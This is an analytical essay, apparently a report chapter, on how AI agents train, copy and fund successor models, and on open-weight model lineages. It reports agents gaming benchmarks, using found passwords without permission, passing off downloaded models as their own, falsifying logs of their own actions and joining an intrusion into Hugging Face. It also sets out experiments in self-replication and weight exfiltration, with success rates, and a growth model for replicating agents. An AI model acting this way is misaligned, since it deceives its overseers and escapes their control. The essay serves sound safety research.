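Rewriting a scaffold takes ordinary programming, while training a model also takes data, chips and a lot of judgement about what will work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could train a model on their own. Each agent was given a small base model, which had been pre-trained but not post-trained, and told to raise its score on one test. The agent had internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, but no starter code or training data. The study used four base models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

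In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 collected about 203,000 coding examples and began training a model on them, but ran out of time. It cut the number to 20,000, fixed a missing file and trained again on 30,000. The model's score on a coding test rose from 0% to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees, plus chip rental.

Across all the models and tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had post-trained. Without any training, the same base models averaged 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples, so much of what the agents taught them may have been how to lay out an answer. Agents did better when they could concentrate on one skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own post-trained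 version, built for many purposes, scored 67%.

More recent agents have come closer to the developers' results. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives scores for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score from 4.5% to 36.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8%, while the official version scored 44.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the March average, which covered four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one on function calling, 93.5% to 84%, but trailed it on creative writing, 13.6% to 49.2%.

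Some agents in the March experiment cheated by training on the test questions, using passwords they had found to generate data with paid services without permission, or submitting a downloaded finished model as their own work. An AI judge looked for contaminated data and substituted models, and any run it caught received the base model's score. Of these forms of cheating, substitution matters most for tracing descent. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records, but a record based on the agent's report would list the wrong parent for a substituted model, so developers would need to compare the models' weights.

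Even in an honest run, it is unclear whose descendant the new model is. When Claude trains Gemma, the weights come from Gemma, which people chose for the task. Claude supplies the data and the method, much as a breeder or a teacher might. The new model can inherit Claude's traits only through Claude's choice of data and method, or through examples that Claude writes for it. The benchmark also doesn't reward successful agents by copying them, since the agent that trains the best model gets only a higher score.

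Inheritance would be more direct if a model trained in this way could train the next one. RSI-Dojo takes a step in that direction by generating large numbers of practice tasks in post-training, so that researchers can collect records of agents attempting them and train a base model on those records. The model's weights would then contain skill at training models, which every copy and fine-tuned derivative would tend to inherit. People would still decide which of those models to run and what to run them on.

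### What training data can carry

When an agent writes training examples, it may pass on more than it was asked to teach. In subliminal learning, for example, a preference for cats passed from a teacher model to a student through lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model, so it is unlikely to occur when Claude trains Gemma. But a company whose agents write data for another model built from the same base would encounter it, and such training may be common when AI helps to develop its own successors.

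Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and depended on details unrelated to animals. They fine-tuned each student on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, then asked it 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted how often the animal appeared in its replies. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in an open Qwen model only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. By changing the size of the add-on that LoRA trains, Nief and colleagues also transmitted a liking for eagles, owls and wolves, but never for dolphins, and they could not produce the effect at all in Llama 3.1. Changing the opening instructions could also switch the effect off. One student trained with instructions that used the name ChatGPT for it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same instructions, but in 0.9% when the test instructions used the name Qwen instead.

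Subliminal learning is weak evidence that AI systems will shape their successors by accident, because a trait that can vanish when someone rewrites a prompt is unlikely to last through many generations of models. It still shows that developers cannot check for inherited traits just by reading the training data. They would have to test the student model with the same instructions it had during training, because a test with different instructions could miss a preference that appears in nearly every answer under the original ones.

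### Did the Hugging Face agents reproduce?

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these experiments, and the agents organised much of their work themselves. OpenAI's researchers had started tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the intrusion. METR thinks their main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research investigator who summarised the inquiry, also reports this as the most common motive in the agents' recorded reasoning.

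OpenAI's researchers launched the agents in batches, so the agents were not reproducing themselves, and one that joined the intrusion did not get more copies than one that refused. Selection also had little heritable variation to act on, since most of the activity came from a single internal model and only about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents differed mainly in their tasks and in how much computing power they could use.

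METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, to give other agents information about the scorer. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. Animals sometimes sacrifice themselves for relatives, and natural selection can favour this because the relatives pass on the same genes. These agents shared weights but had no next generation, so their willingness to help must have another source, most likely their training.

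Other agents did build on their notes. One agent gave its findings to another that had the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the second agent went on to direct work by hundreds of others. METR calls the second agent the first one's successor, but OpenAI had started it separately and it inherited only text. Agents also shared a method of falsifying parts of the record of their own actions, and improved it several times. METR found the method in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Agents copied and altered these techniques and kept the ones they found useful, without any person choosing among them. This is the closest thing in the incident to outside selection, although the agents were selecting methods rather than other agents.

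The message board cannot have been the only source of the behaviour. Agents had been using an earlier board since May, but OpenAI accidentally erased it in early July while repairing the software that hosted it. By 8 July, agents had built another. They could not have learned how from the erased messages, so either the tendency was in the weights or the tasks would have led any capable agent to do the same.

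OpenAI found evidence for both. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model. During that run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this. Agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages. OpenAI believes this began when models generalised from tasks that had taught them to work in teams. As with Anthropic's faulty training environments, the developer's scoring seems to have strengthened a trait that the developer did not want.

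How strongly the model showed the trait depended on its scaffold. In a later OpenAI evaluation, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The July test lacked those safeguards. They would suppress the behaviour without removing it from the weights, so it might return if someone copied the weights into a different scaffold. OpenAI has quarantined the internal model's weights, which should keep that model from leaving descendants. Any other model from the same training run could have the same tendency and would need to be checked separately.

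## Agents that copy themselves and pay for their own computing

OpenAI's researchers launched the agents that hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI paid for the chips they ran on. To reproduce without people, an agent would have to get a model's weights, obtain computing power, install and start a working copy, earn enough to cover its bills, and keep running when somebody tries to shut it down. If it lacks any of these abilities, people can still stop it from replicating. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues named a similar set of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation": acquiring resources, making copies and coping with new obstacles.

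The weights are the easiest part to copy for an agent that runs on an open-weight model, since anyone can download them. An agent that runs on Claude or GPT normally has no access to its own weights. It can copy its scaffold to another machine, but both copies must keep buying answers from the developer, who can cut them off.

### Copying onto a prepared machine

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). A few months later, the group extended the work to 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They gave each model the same scaffold and told it to create a running copy of itself on a second machine. The agent had to log in, transfer its own weights and code, install any missing software, and start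 the copy. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately from the original and answered a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the two best succeeded in seven. A model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

The agents worked out the steps themselves, but the researchers had set up much of what they needed. The instruction contained the login details, the second machine came with a powerful chip, and both "machines" were isolated compartments on one physical server. Nobody charged for the computing or tried to stop the copying. Pan and colleagues think OpenAI and Google had found much less ability in their own models because the companies had not drawn out the models' best performance. The companies' tests also included different subtasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, which may explain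 part of the gap.

Müller and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI systems have replicated "without explicit prompting", which is a generous reading. In the relevant scenario, an agent read in a file that a new version would permanently replace it, along with an instruction to try to maintain the system's "persistent operation" during the upgrade. It copied itself to another server, though nobody had told it to do that specifically. In another scenario, which the researchers ran once, they told an agent to prevent its process from being killed, and it arranged for its program to restart automatically. Both cases show what agents can do when told to stay running, but they don't show that agents have a drive to survive.

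### Breaking in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research gave their agents no login details. The agents had to find a security flaw in a web application, take control of the server behind it, and set up a working copy of a model and its scaffold there. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments.

| Model | Successful runs, leaving out refusals | Whose weights it copied |
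|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | Its own |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | Qwen's |

The Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's to install. The 81% is therefore Opus 4.6's success rate at installing another company's model, which would be useful to a hacker but is not reproduction. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 requests, and its success rate drops to 7% if those count as failures. But the refusals were inconsistent, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

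The three Claude models came out within nine months of one another, and the main improvement was in setting up the copied model. Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in every run it did not refuse, while Opus 4.6 did so in 97%. But Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the copied model to respond. Opus 4.6 was much better at installing the software and fixing whatever went wrong.

A copy also has to be able to make further copies. In one trial, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B. It broke into the second machine and started a copy there, which did the same to the third, and so on. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment. In a larger series with Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers restarted each stage from a copy that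 had worked. The success rate was 19% at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, about one chain in a thousand would reach a third copy if each copy had one attempt, and more would if copies could keep trying.

The researchers again made the task easier than it would be elsewhere, by telling the agent which server to attack and giving that server a single simple flaw, no defences and suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the hardest step in the real world would probably be finding vulnerable servers with such chips, but they did not test this step. Müller and colleagues describe the result as "unauthorized self-copying", but the researchers had assigned the agents their targets. The experiment tested whether agents can replicate, not whether they are inclined to, as The Decoder notes in *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

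An agent needs no such inclination if a person gives it the instruction. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own. A criminal would have to decide to release a self-copying agent, but its later copies would need no further human decision.

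### How the separate skills add up

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the steps separately with a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks, which are simplified and run under controlled conditions, include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing from a cloud company.

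An agent that scores 60% on separate tasks would have a much lower chance of completing the whole sequence. With an independent 60% chance at each of five steps, it would complete all five on the first try about 8% of the time. AISI adds that a real agent would have to do all this without anyone noticing.

The models AISI tested in 2025 were best at obtaining money and computing, and weaker at installing themselves on a machine and staying there. Air and colleagues' later results suggest that installing themselves is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models. Their ability to stay there has been tested less, and nobody in the Palisade experiments was looking for the copies.

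AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, but other researchers have provoked attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. They also cite 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. So a model that never tries to replicate in ordinary use may still try in circumstances testers did not anticipate.

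Anthropic and OpenAI have made autonomous replication less central to their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026, according to Air and colleagues, while OpenAI moved it to a research category. Neither company now has to stop a release because a model has become good at replicating. There may be good reasons for this, since an agent can do a lot of damage without copying itself.

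### Can an agent earn its keep?

An agent that rents its computing has to earn more than it spends, and there is much less evidence on whether agents can do this. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, where it had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. For a second phase, Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, added a second agent as chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Direct discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop made money, although the agents still had serious weaknesses when working alone.

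Agents look better at business in simulations. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, leading models made average profits of thousands of dollars, compared with $844 for a human. Some runs still collapsed as the record of past events grew. Anthropic's staff found inventive ways to get free tungsten, and simulated customers are unlikely to be as resourceful.

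Neither result shows that an agent could support itself. An agent that buys goods for $950 and sells them for $1,000 over a week earns $50, or about $7 a day. That may be a respectable profit for a small office shop, but it would not cover the rent on an AI chip. In the real shop, people also did the physical work, and the companies running it owned the money. An owner can close a profitable shop and keep the profits, so making a profit does not give the agent the power to keep running.

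Some developers are trying to give agents money of their own. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools, published between December 2024 and July 2025, that connect AI agents to financial services. New tools increasingly let agents make transfers and trades as well as read data. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) lists services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and some cloud services that sell computing the same way. An agent that controls a cryptocurrency wallet can pay such a service without a bank account. These tools let agents make payments but don't ensure that agents can earn the money.

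The most ambitious of these projects is Automaton, an open-source agent from Conway Research that is meant to pay for its own computing, improve itself and make copies. Its maker, Sigil Wen, has set the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said in a February 2026 interview that thousands of the agents were already running, and that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed for revenue. Nobody has independently confirmed either figure. The second also measures spending rather than income, and an agent that runs on credit somebody gave it is subsidized. COAI Research's *Position* calls the claim that Automaton earns its own existence "provocative", which seems right while its accounts are unpublished.

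Spore.fun, which began in 2024, has gone further in separating agents' money from that of their makers. Its agents run on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes special hardware that lets an agent create and seal the keys to its wallet, so that even the person who launched it can't take them. The agents pay their running costs by issuing cryptocurrency tokens that people can buy, and they breed successors. An observational study that the paper cites found that some agents died out, some exploited the platform's rules, and descendants came to behave differently from one another.

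According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent may produce two offspring once its token reaches a "fully diluted valuation" of $500,000, and the token's holders then vote on proposals that determine the offspring's characteristics. This resembles natural selection, but human buyers decide which agents breed and human voters influence the traits. The valuation is the token's latest price multiplied by all the tokens that could ever exist, not the agent's income. A billion tokens at a twentieth of a cent each would reach $500,000 even if only a few hundred dollars had changed hands. Money from selling tokens is closer to investment than to earnings, and it could stop when buyers lose interest.

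An older project shows that such a scheme requires little intelligence. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that its makers ran on a test network in 2022 to create artificial agents that live for themselves rather than as tools for people. Coins on a test network have no market value, so the trial could not show whether anybody would pay the program for its services.

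### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists judge whether a disease will spread by asking how many people each patient infects. The same question works for self-funding agents. Let y be a copy's daily income after all expenses except computing, k the daily cost of the computing, d the chance on any day that somebody shuts the copy down, and s the cost of setting up a new copy. If d stays constant, a copy lasts 1/d days on average. It saves y − k each day, so it saves (y − k)/d over its life. Dividing that by the price of a copy gives the reproduction number:

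R = (y − k)/(d × s)

In an example with invented figures, each copy of an agent earns $30 a day, costs $24 a day to run, and has a 0.1 chance of being shut down each day. A new copy costs $40. Each copy saves $6 a day for an average of ten days, and that $60 pays for 1.5 new copies. R, the average number of new copies each copy pays for, is above 1, so the population tends to grow.

If shutdowns become twice as common, a copy lasts five days and saves $30, enough to pay for 0.75 of a copy. The population then tends to die out gradually. One released copy leads on average to 0.75 copies, which lead to 0.75 × 0.75, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.75), or four copies, including the one released. Releasing a thousand copies would therefore produce about four thousand in total before the last one stopped.

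| Change to the example | Saved per day | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | 1.5 |
| Shutdowns twice as common | $6 | 0.75 |
| New copies twice as expensive | $6 | 0.75 |
| Income a tenth lower | $3 | 0.75 |
| Income a fifth higher | $12 | 3 |
| Computing twice as expensive | −$18 | No copies |

A small change in income has as much effect as a doubling of shutdowns, because the agent depends on the narrow difference between its income and its running cost. The example's running cost of $24 a day is realistic for a small model. Air and colleagues put the price of renting the single chip that Qwen3.6-27B needs at $1 to $2 an hour, so $24 a day is the bottom of the range. At $2 an hour, the agent in the example would lose money every day. Qwen3.5-122B needs two newer chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour, so a copy would have to earn more than $120 to $192 a day to save anything.

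Growth also depends on how much of its earnings each copy keeps. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes copies that keep everything they earn and copies that share revenue with their developer, as a kind of tax. A developer who took a third of the $6 surplus would reduce R from 1.5 to 1, and the income would give the developer a reason to let the population continue.

The formula assumes that all copies are alike, that income and costs stay the same as the population grows, that agents spend their whole surplus on copying, and that shutdowns are independent. Independence is doubtful for identical agents, since whatever exposes one may expose them all. The formula also assumes that an agent's savings remain available after it is shut down. If each copy must instead save the full $40 by itself and loses its savings at shutdown, many will be shut down with $20 or $30 unspent, and R falls from 1.5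 to about 1.05. Agents that pooled their money would avoid most of this drop.

R is an average, so a line that begins with one copy can die out by chance. If new copies appear at random times at the rate in the example, a single released agent's line has about a two-in-three chance of dying out. R also doesn't measure how fast the population grows. In the example, each copy pays for 0.15 new copies a day and has a 0.1 chance of being lost each day, so with pooled savings the population grows by 5% a day and doubles in about two weeks. An agent that earned and spent a hundred times as slowly, and lasted a hundred times as long, would have the same R but take years to become a problem.

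Agents that steal their computing don't pay for running costs or new copies, so their growth is limited by how many suitable machines they can find and take over. Suppose a copy lasts ten days, the typical time that Air and colleagues cite for a company to detect an intruder, and succeeds against one suitable machine in three, as Qwen3.6-27B did. It would need to find more than three such machines in those ten days for R to exceed 1. Making a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, so time is not the constraint. Palisade has published a simulator that extrapolates how such agents might spread in the real world, but R depends heavily on how many suitable machines an agent could find, which nobody has measured.

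### What stands in the way

Chips are the most obvious obstacle. Few of the servers that an intruder can reach over the internet have chips able to run a capable model, though that share is growing. Renting chips is easier, and cloud companies probably could not block it completely, because an agent renting a few would look much like a small business. They could make it harder by checking customers' identities. An agent might get past such checks by forging an identity or paying a person to open the account, or it might pay in cryptocurrency where a seller accepts it. Each workaround costs money and creates a record that investigators could follow, so identity checks can reduce R even when agents sometimes evade them. A rule like the one Rana and Singh propose, which would prevent agents from obtaining cloud computing by themselves, would work partly in this way.

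The models most likely to earn a good income are large and need a lot of hardware, and most belong to companies that don't release the weights. Smaller open-weight models are cheap to run but less capable. This trade-off is becoming less severe. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on hardware that a well-off hobbyist could buy, did better in the Palisade experiments than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. An escaped agent could also use a smaller model in place of its own, though its descendants might then lose the abilities that had helped it escape.

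Cheaper computing also helps these agents' competitors, which limits how much the agents gain from it. Suppose an agent earns its income by fixing bugs for small businesses. Any company can download the same model, rent the same chip and sell the same service. The company doesn't have to hide, and it can give customers a person to call when something breaks. Competition would push the price of the work towards the cost of running the model. The agent in the example stops reproducing if its income falls by a fifth, from $30 to $24. Competition from legitimate services may therefore limit honest self-funding agents more than any regulator does. Agents that live by fraud or extortion don't compete with law-abiding firms, but they give victims and police a reason to look for them, which raises d.

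Most of these obstacles lower R but don't rule out a value above 1. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) argues, in a passage that Pan and colleagues quote, that the risk from misaligned agents is limited while people can easily catch them and shut them down. Agents that could replicate would have ways to avoid shutdown, which would raise that limit.

Even if this is so, replication may not be the most important danger. A population of agents that barely covered its computing bills would have little left for anything else, and agents clever enough to earn far more would also be dangerous inside a company. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, which its author calls a rough attempt, tries to define a threshold at which replicating agents might pose a significant risk. An R above 1 would be an incomplete threshold, because a growing population of incompetent agents might be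 no worse a nuisance than spam, while a few capable agents with an R of 0.9 could do serious harm before they died out.

There is more reason to worry if the agents can improve themselves. Even modest success at rewriting their scaffolds or training better models would raise their income, and they could spend the savings on more improvement. A pause in development by the leading companies would not stop them. If the copies differed from one another, selection would favour whatever raised R, such as working better or hiding better. No experiment has yet combined the abilities this requires. The agents that copied themselves earned no money, and the ones that ran a shop had owners who could close it.

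## Open-weight models and their derivatives

An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download its own weights, but so far people, or software they have set up, make nearly all the copies. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, had more than three million of them by 2026. Most are altered versions of a few originals. The original developers no longer decide which of these variants spread, so open-weight models offer a chance to study selection when a great many people do the selecting.

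### What a developer gives up

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use a model, ban users, tighten safeguards when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights. The developer can release a corrected version later, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

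Some old models stay in circulation because nobody updates the software that downloads them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models from before 2023 still received a disproportionate number of downloads from Hugging Face for this reason. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses.

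The developer also gives up control over who modifies the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals without fine-tuning. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

A developer still decides what the model learns before release. According to the same report, removing harmful topics from the pre-training data may prevent misuse more robustly than adding refusals afterwards, presumably because fine-tuning can't uncover something the model never learned. Someone could still teach it the missing material, but would have to find the data and pay for the training.

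### What descendants keep and lose

Fine-tuning usually preserves most of the parent's abilities, but it can overwrite skills that the new training data doesn't exercise. Gilestro trained three lineages of small language models for six generations, teaching each lineage a new skill every generation. Each training set mixed 300 examples of the new skill with 150 of the lineage's older ones. With this practice, lineages that did not have to merge with others kept their first skill, and their accuracy on it rose from 85% to 88%. People who fine-tune for a single purpose have less reason to include such practice, and someone who wants a model without refusals will deliberately leave it out.

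Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually by averaging them, so the child has several parents. It works best when the parents started from the same base model. Gilestro merged three models that each specialized in a different kind of puzzle, and the child answered 65% of questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best parent. On harder puzzles, with a larger base model, averaging only matched the best parent. Averaging three parents shrinks a change found in only one of them to a third of its size, which weakens useful skills and unwanted habits alike.

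Repeated merging can do much more damage. In the six-generation experiment, lineages that had to merge with a contemporary in every generation ended at 27% accuracy, while those that never merged reached about 80%. Parents that had learned conflicting ways to answer the same kind of question produced worse children, although this did not explain when the collapse began. Merging can combine skills from separate lineages, but people need to test the results and sometimes decline to merge.

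Compression changes a model less than other modifications do. Quantization, the most common form, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine, but the model loses some accuracy. Quantized models rarely have descendants, but people download them a lot. Among models created in the year to August 2025, a community that repackages models for the program LM Studio accounted for 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. The people who choose which models to compress therefore help to decide which ones spread.

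Distillation passes on only what appears in the teacher's outputs, so rare traits are the most likely to disappear. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits in thirty styles, then trained each new copy on the previous copy's images. After fifteen generations, the latest copy produced only one style. When a tenth of the training images were real, all thirty styles survived.

Suppose a teacher model shows some useful caution in one of every 10,000 answers. If a student model is trained on 1,000 of the teacher's answers, as few as some researchers have used, there is about a 90% chance that none of them shows that caution. The student might already have it from its own earlier training, and a developer could deliberately ask the teacher about dangerous situations to get more cautious answers. Gilestro's experiments did not test safety behaviour, so the comparison with them is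 only suggestive.

### The family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and rebuilt their family trees using tags that uploaders can add to name a derivative's parent. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contained 147 models over five generations. Its base model had 18 children, but only two of them, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some models in other trees were nearly 40 generations from their earliest recorded ancestor.

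Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the words in models' tags, which list things like licence, language and task. They repeated the comparison with model cards, the documents that describe models to users. Related models resembled one another more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. If the changes had been random, each child would have departed from the parent in its own way, and the two would have resembled the parent more than each other. The children must therefore have been changing in similar directions.

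The study did not compare weights or outputs, so it doesn't show that the siblings behave alike. Fine-tuning programs also generate some of the records, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Two people who used the same program could produce similar records for quite different models.

Laufer and colleagues found three clear trends from parent to child:

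- **Licences became looser.** The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases, typically from a restrictive one to a permissive one. Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass on its terms with any derivative, yet its most common replacements were licences with no such requirement.
- **Language lists became shorter.** Base models often listed many languages, while their descendants tended to list only a few and drifted towards English.
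- **Documentation became thinner.** A parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits explain these trends. That is plausible, but in the Price equation these trends would count as changes between parent and copy, not as selection. Laufer and colleagues did not test whether a loose licence gives a model more descendants.

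The trees also have gaps. A derivative whose maker doesn't name its parent looks like a new line, and models that one company publishes in different sizes often count as unrelated. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) offers a method for inferring the connections that assumes no intermediate model is missing. That assumption fails when someone fine-tunes a private copy twice and publishes only the second version. The lineage records that Rana and Singh want would have to cover such private steps too.

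*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same data to trace one ability, handling images together with text. When people fine-tuned a text-only model, the child was labeled as having this ability in only 50 of 22,928 cases (0.2%). When the parent had the label, 66% of children kept it. Some labels are wrong, since they show 14 text-only models gaining the ability through quantization, which cannot add it.

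Most models with the ability had no recorded parent, and many of the descendants came from a few of these models. Donut alone was the parent in 28% of the recorded cases where one image-and-text model was fine-tuned into another. This resembles the founder effect in biology, where the descendants of a few birds that colonise an island inherit whatever peculiarities those birds happened to have. If an ability is hard to add, people who want it have to start from one of the few models that have it, and they get that model's other traits as well.

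### When separate choices add up

Boudry would call all this breeding, and expects breeders with different preferences to be less likely to converge on one dangerous type. Their preferences may differ, but they increasingly build on the same family of models. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the base for 1% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. By a standard measure, the February 2026 shares are about as concentrated as they would be if two equally popular families split all the derivatives.

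This result could arise without anyone intending it. A student may choose Qwen because one version fits on her laptop, and a company may choose it because it scores slightly better than the alternatives. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in performance can become a large lead in adoption because people tend to pick the best model by default. Qwen also made up half of the open-weight choices in research papers that used only one family of models, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

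These choices can also spread a trait that nobody was considering. Suppose Qwen models tended to write code with a subtle security flaw. People who chose them for their size or scores would spread the flaw too, just as the simulated market spread bad arithmetic by favouring short answers. Qwen includes many separate base models, so the flaw would reach most derivatives only if it came from something those models share, such as training data. Outsiders are now less able to check the training data of the models people download. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

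Qwen's apparent dominance depends on what one counts. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, DeepSeek handled 31% of open-model text in January 2026 and Xiaomi 27%. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's users too limited a group to be representative. But downloads are also a poor measure of running instances, since a company can download a model once and run a thousand copies, and an automated test might download it every day without using it.

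Variety helps contain a fault when users can see it, suffer from it themselves and have other models to switch to. If Qwen models started giving wrong answers, people could switch to Llama, Gemma or Mistral, and the fault would stop spreading. Users do shift between developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell steeply as independent developers and online communities published more models.

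Variety gives less protection when the person choosing a model benefits and someone else is harmed. A person who wants help with fraud will prefer a model that doesn't refuse. Variety also keeps a dangerous trait from becoming common, but some models may still have it. If one in 10,000 of the three million models on Hugging Face would help a stranger break into a hospital's computers, there would be 300 such models, and a criminal would need only one. With more people independently developing derivatives, there would probably be more of these models.

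Hugging Face could remove all 300 models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described the site as a potential chokepoint for AI policy. Removal would make the models harder to find, but it would not affect copies that people had already downloaded or posted on other sites.

### How far behind the closed models are they?

The danger from a model that can't be recalled depends partly on what it can do. Epoch AI compares the best open and closed models on an index of many benchmarks, and AISI has compared them on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent figure for hacking skills.

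| Measurement | Skills tested | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated company network | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 |

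Estimates differ on whether open models are catching up. AISI found that their lag in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch found that the general gap had widened slightly. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The gap between open and closed models may be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But people who run private tests often access open models through outside services, which may make the models perform worse. Interconnects adds that standard tests run every model in a simple scaffold, unlike the ones models are trained in.

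Even if the estimate of the general gap were doubled, it would be only eight months. A dangerous ability found today only in models that companies can still withdraw may therefore be available within a year in a model that nobody can withdraw. AISI describes the interval as time for defenders to prepare. The short interval also limits what one company can achieve by holding a model back, because open developers could publish a similar model before a long pause ended if they kept up their pace.

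### A release that nobody can undo

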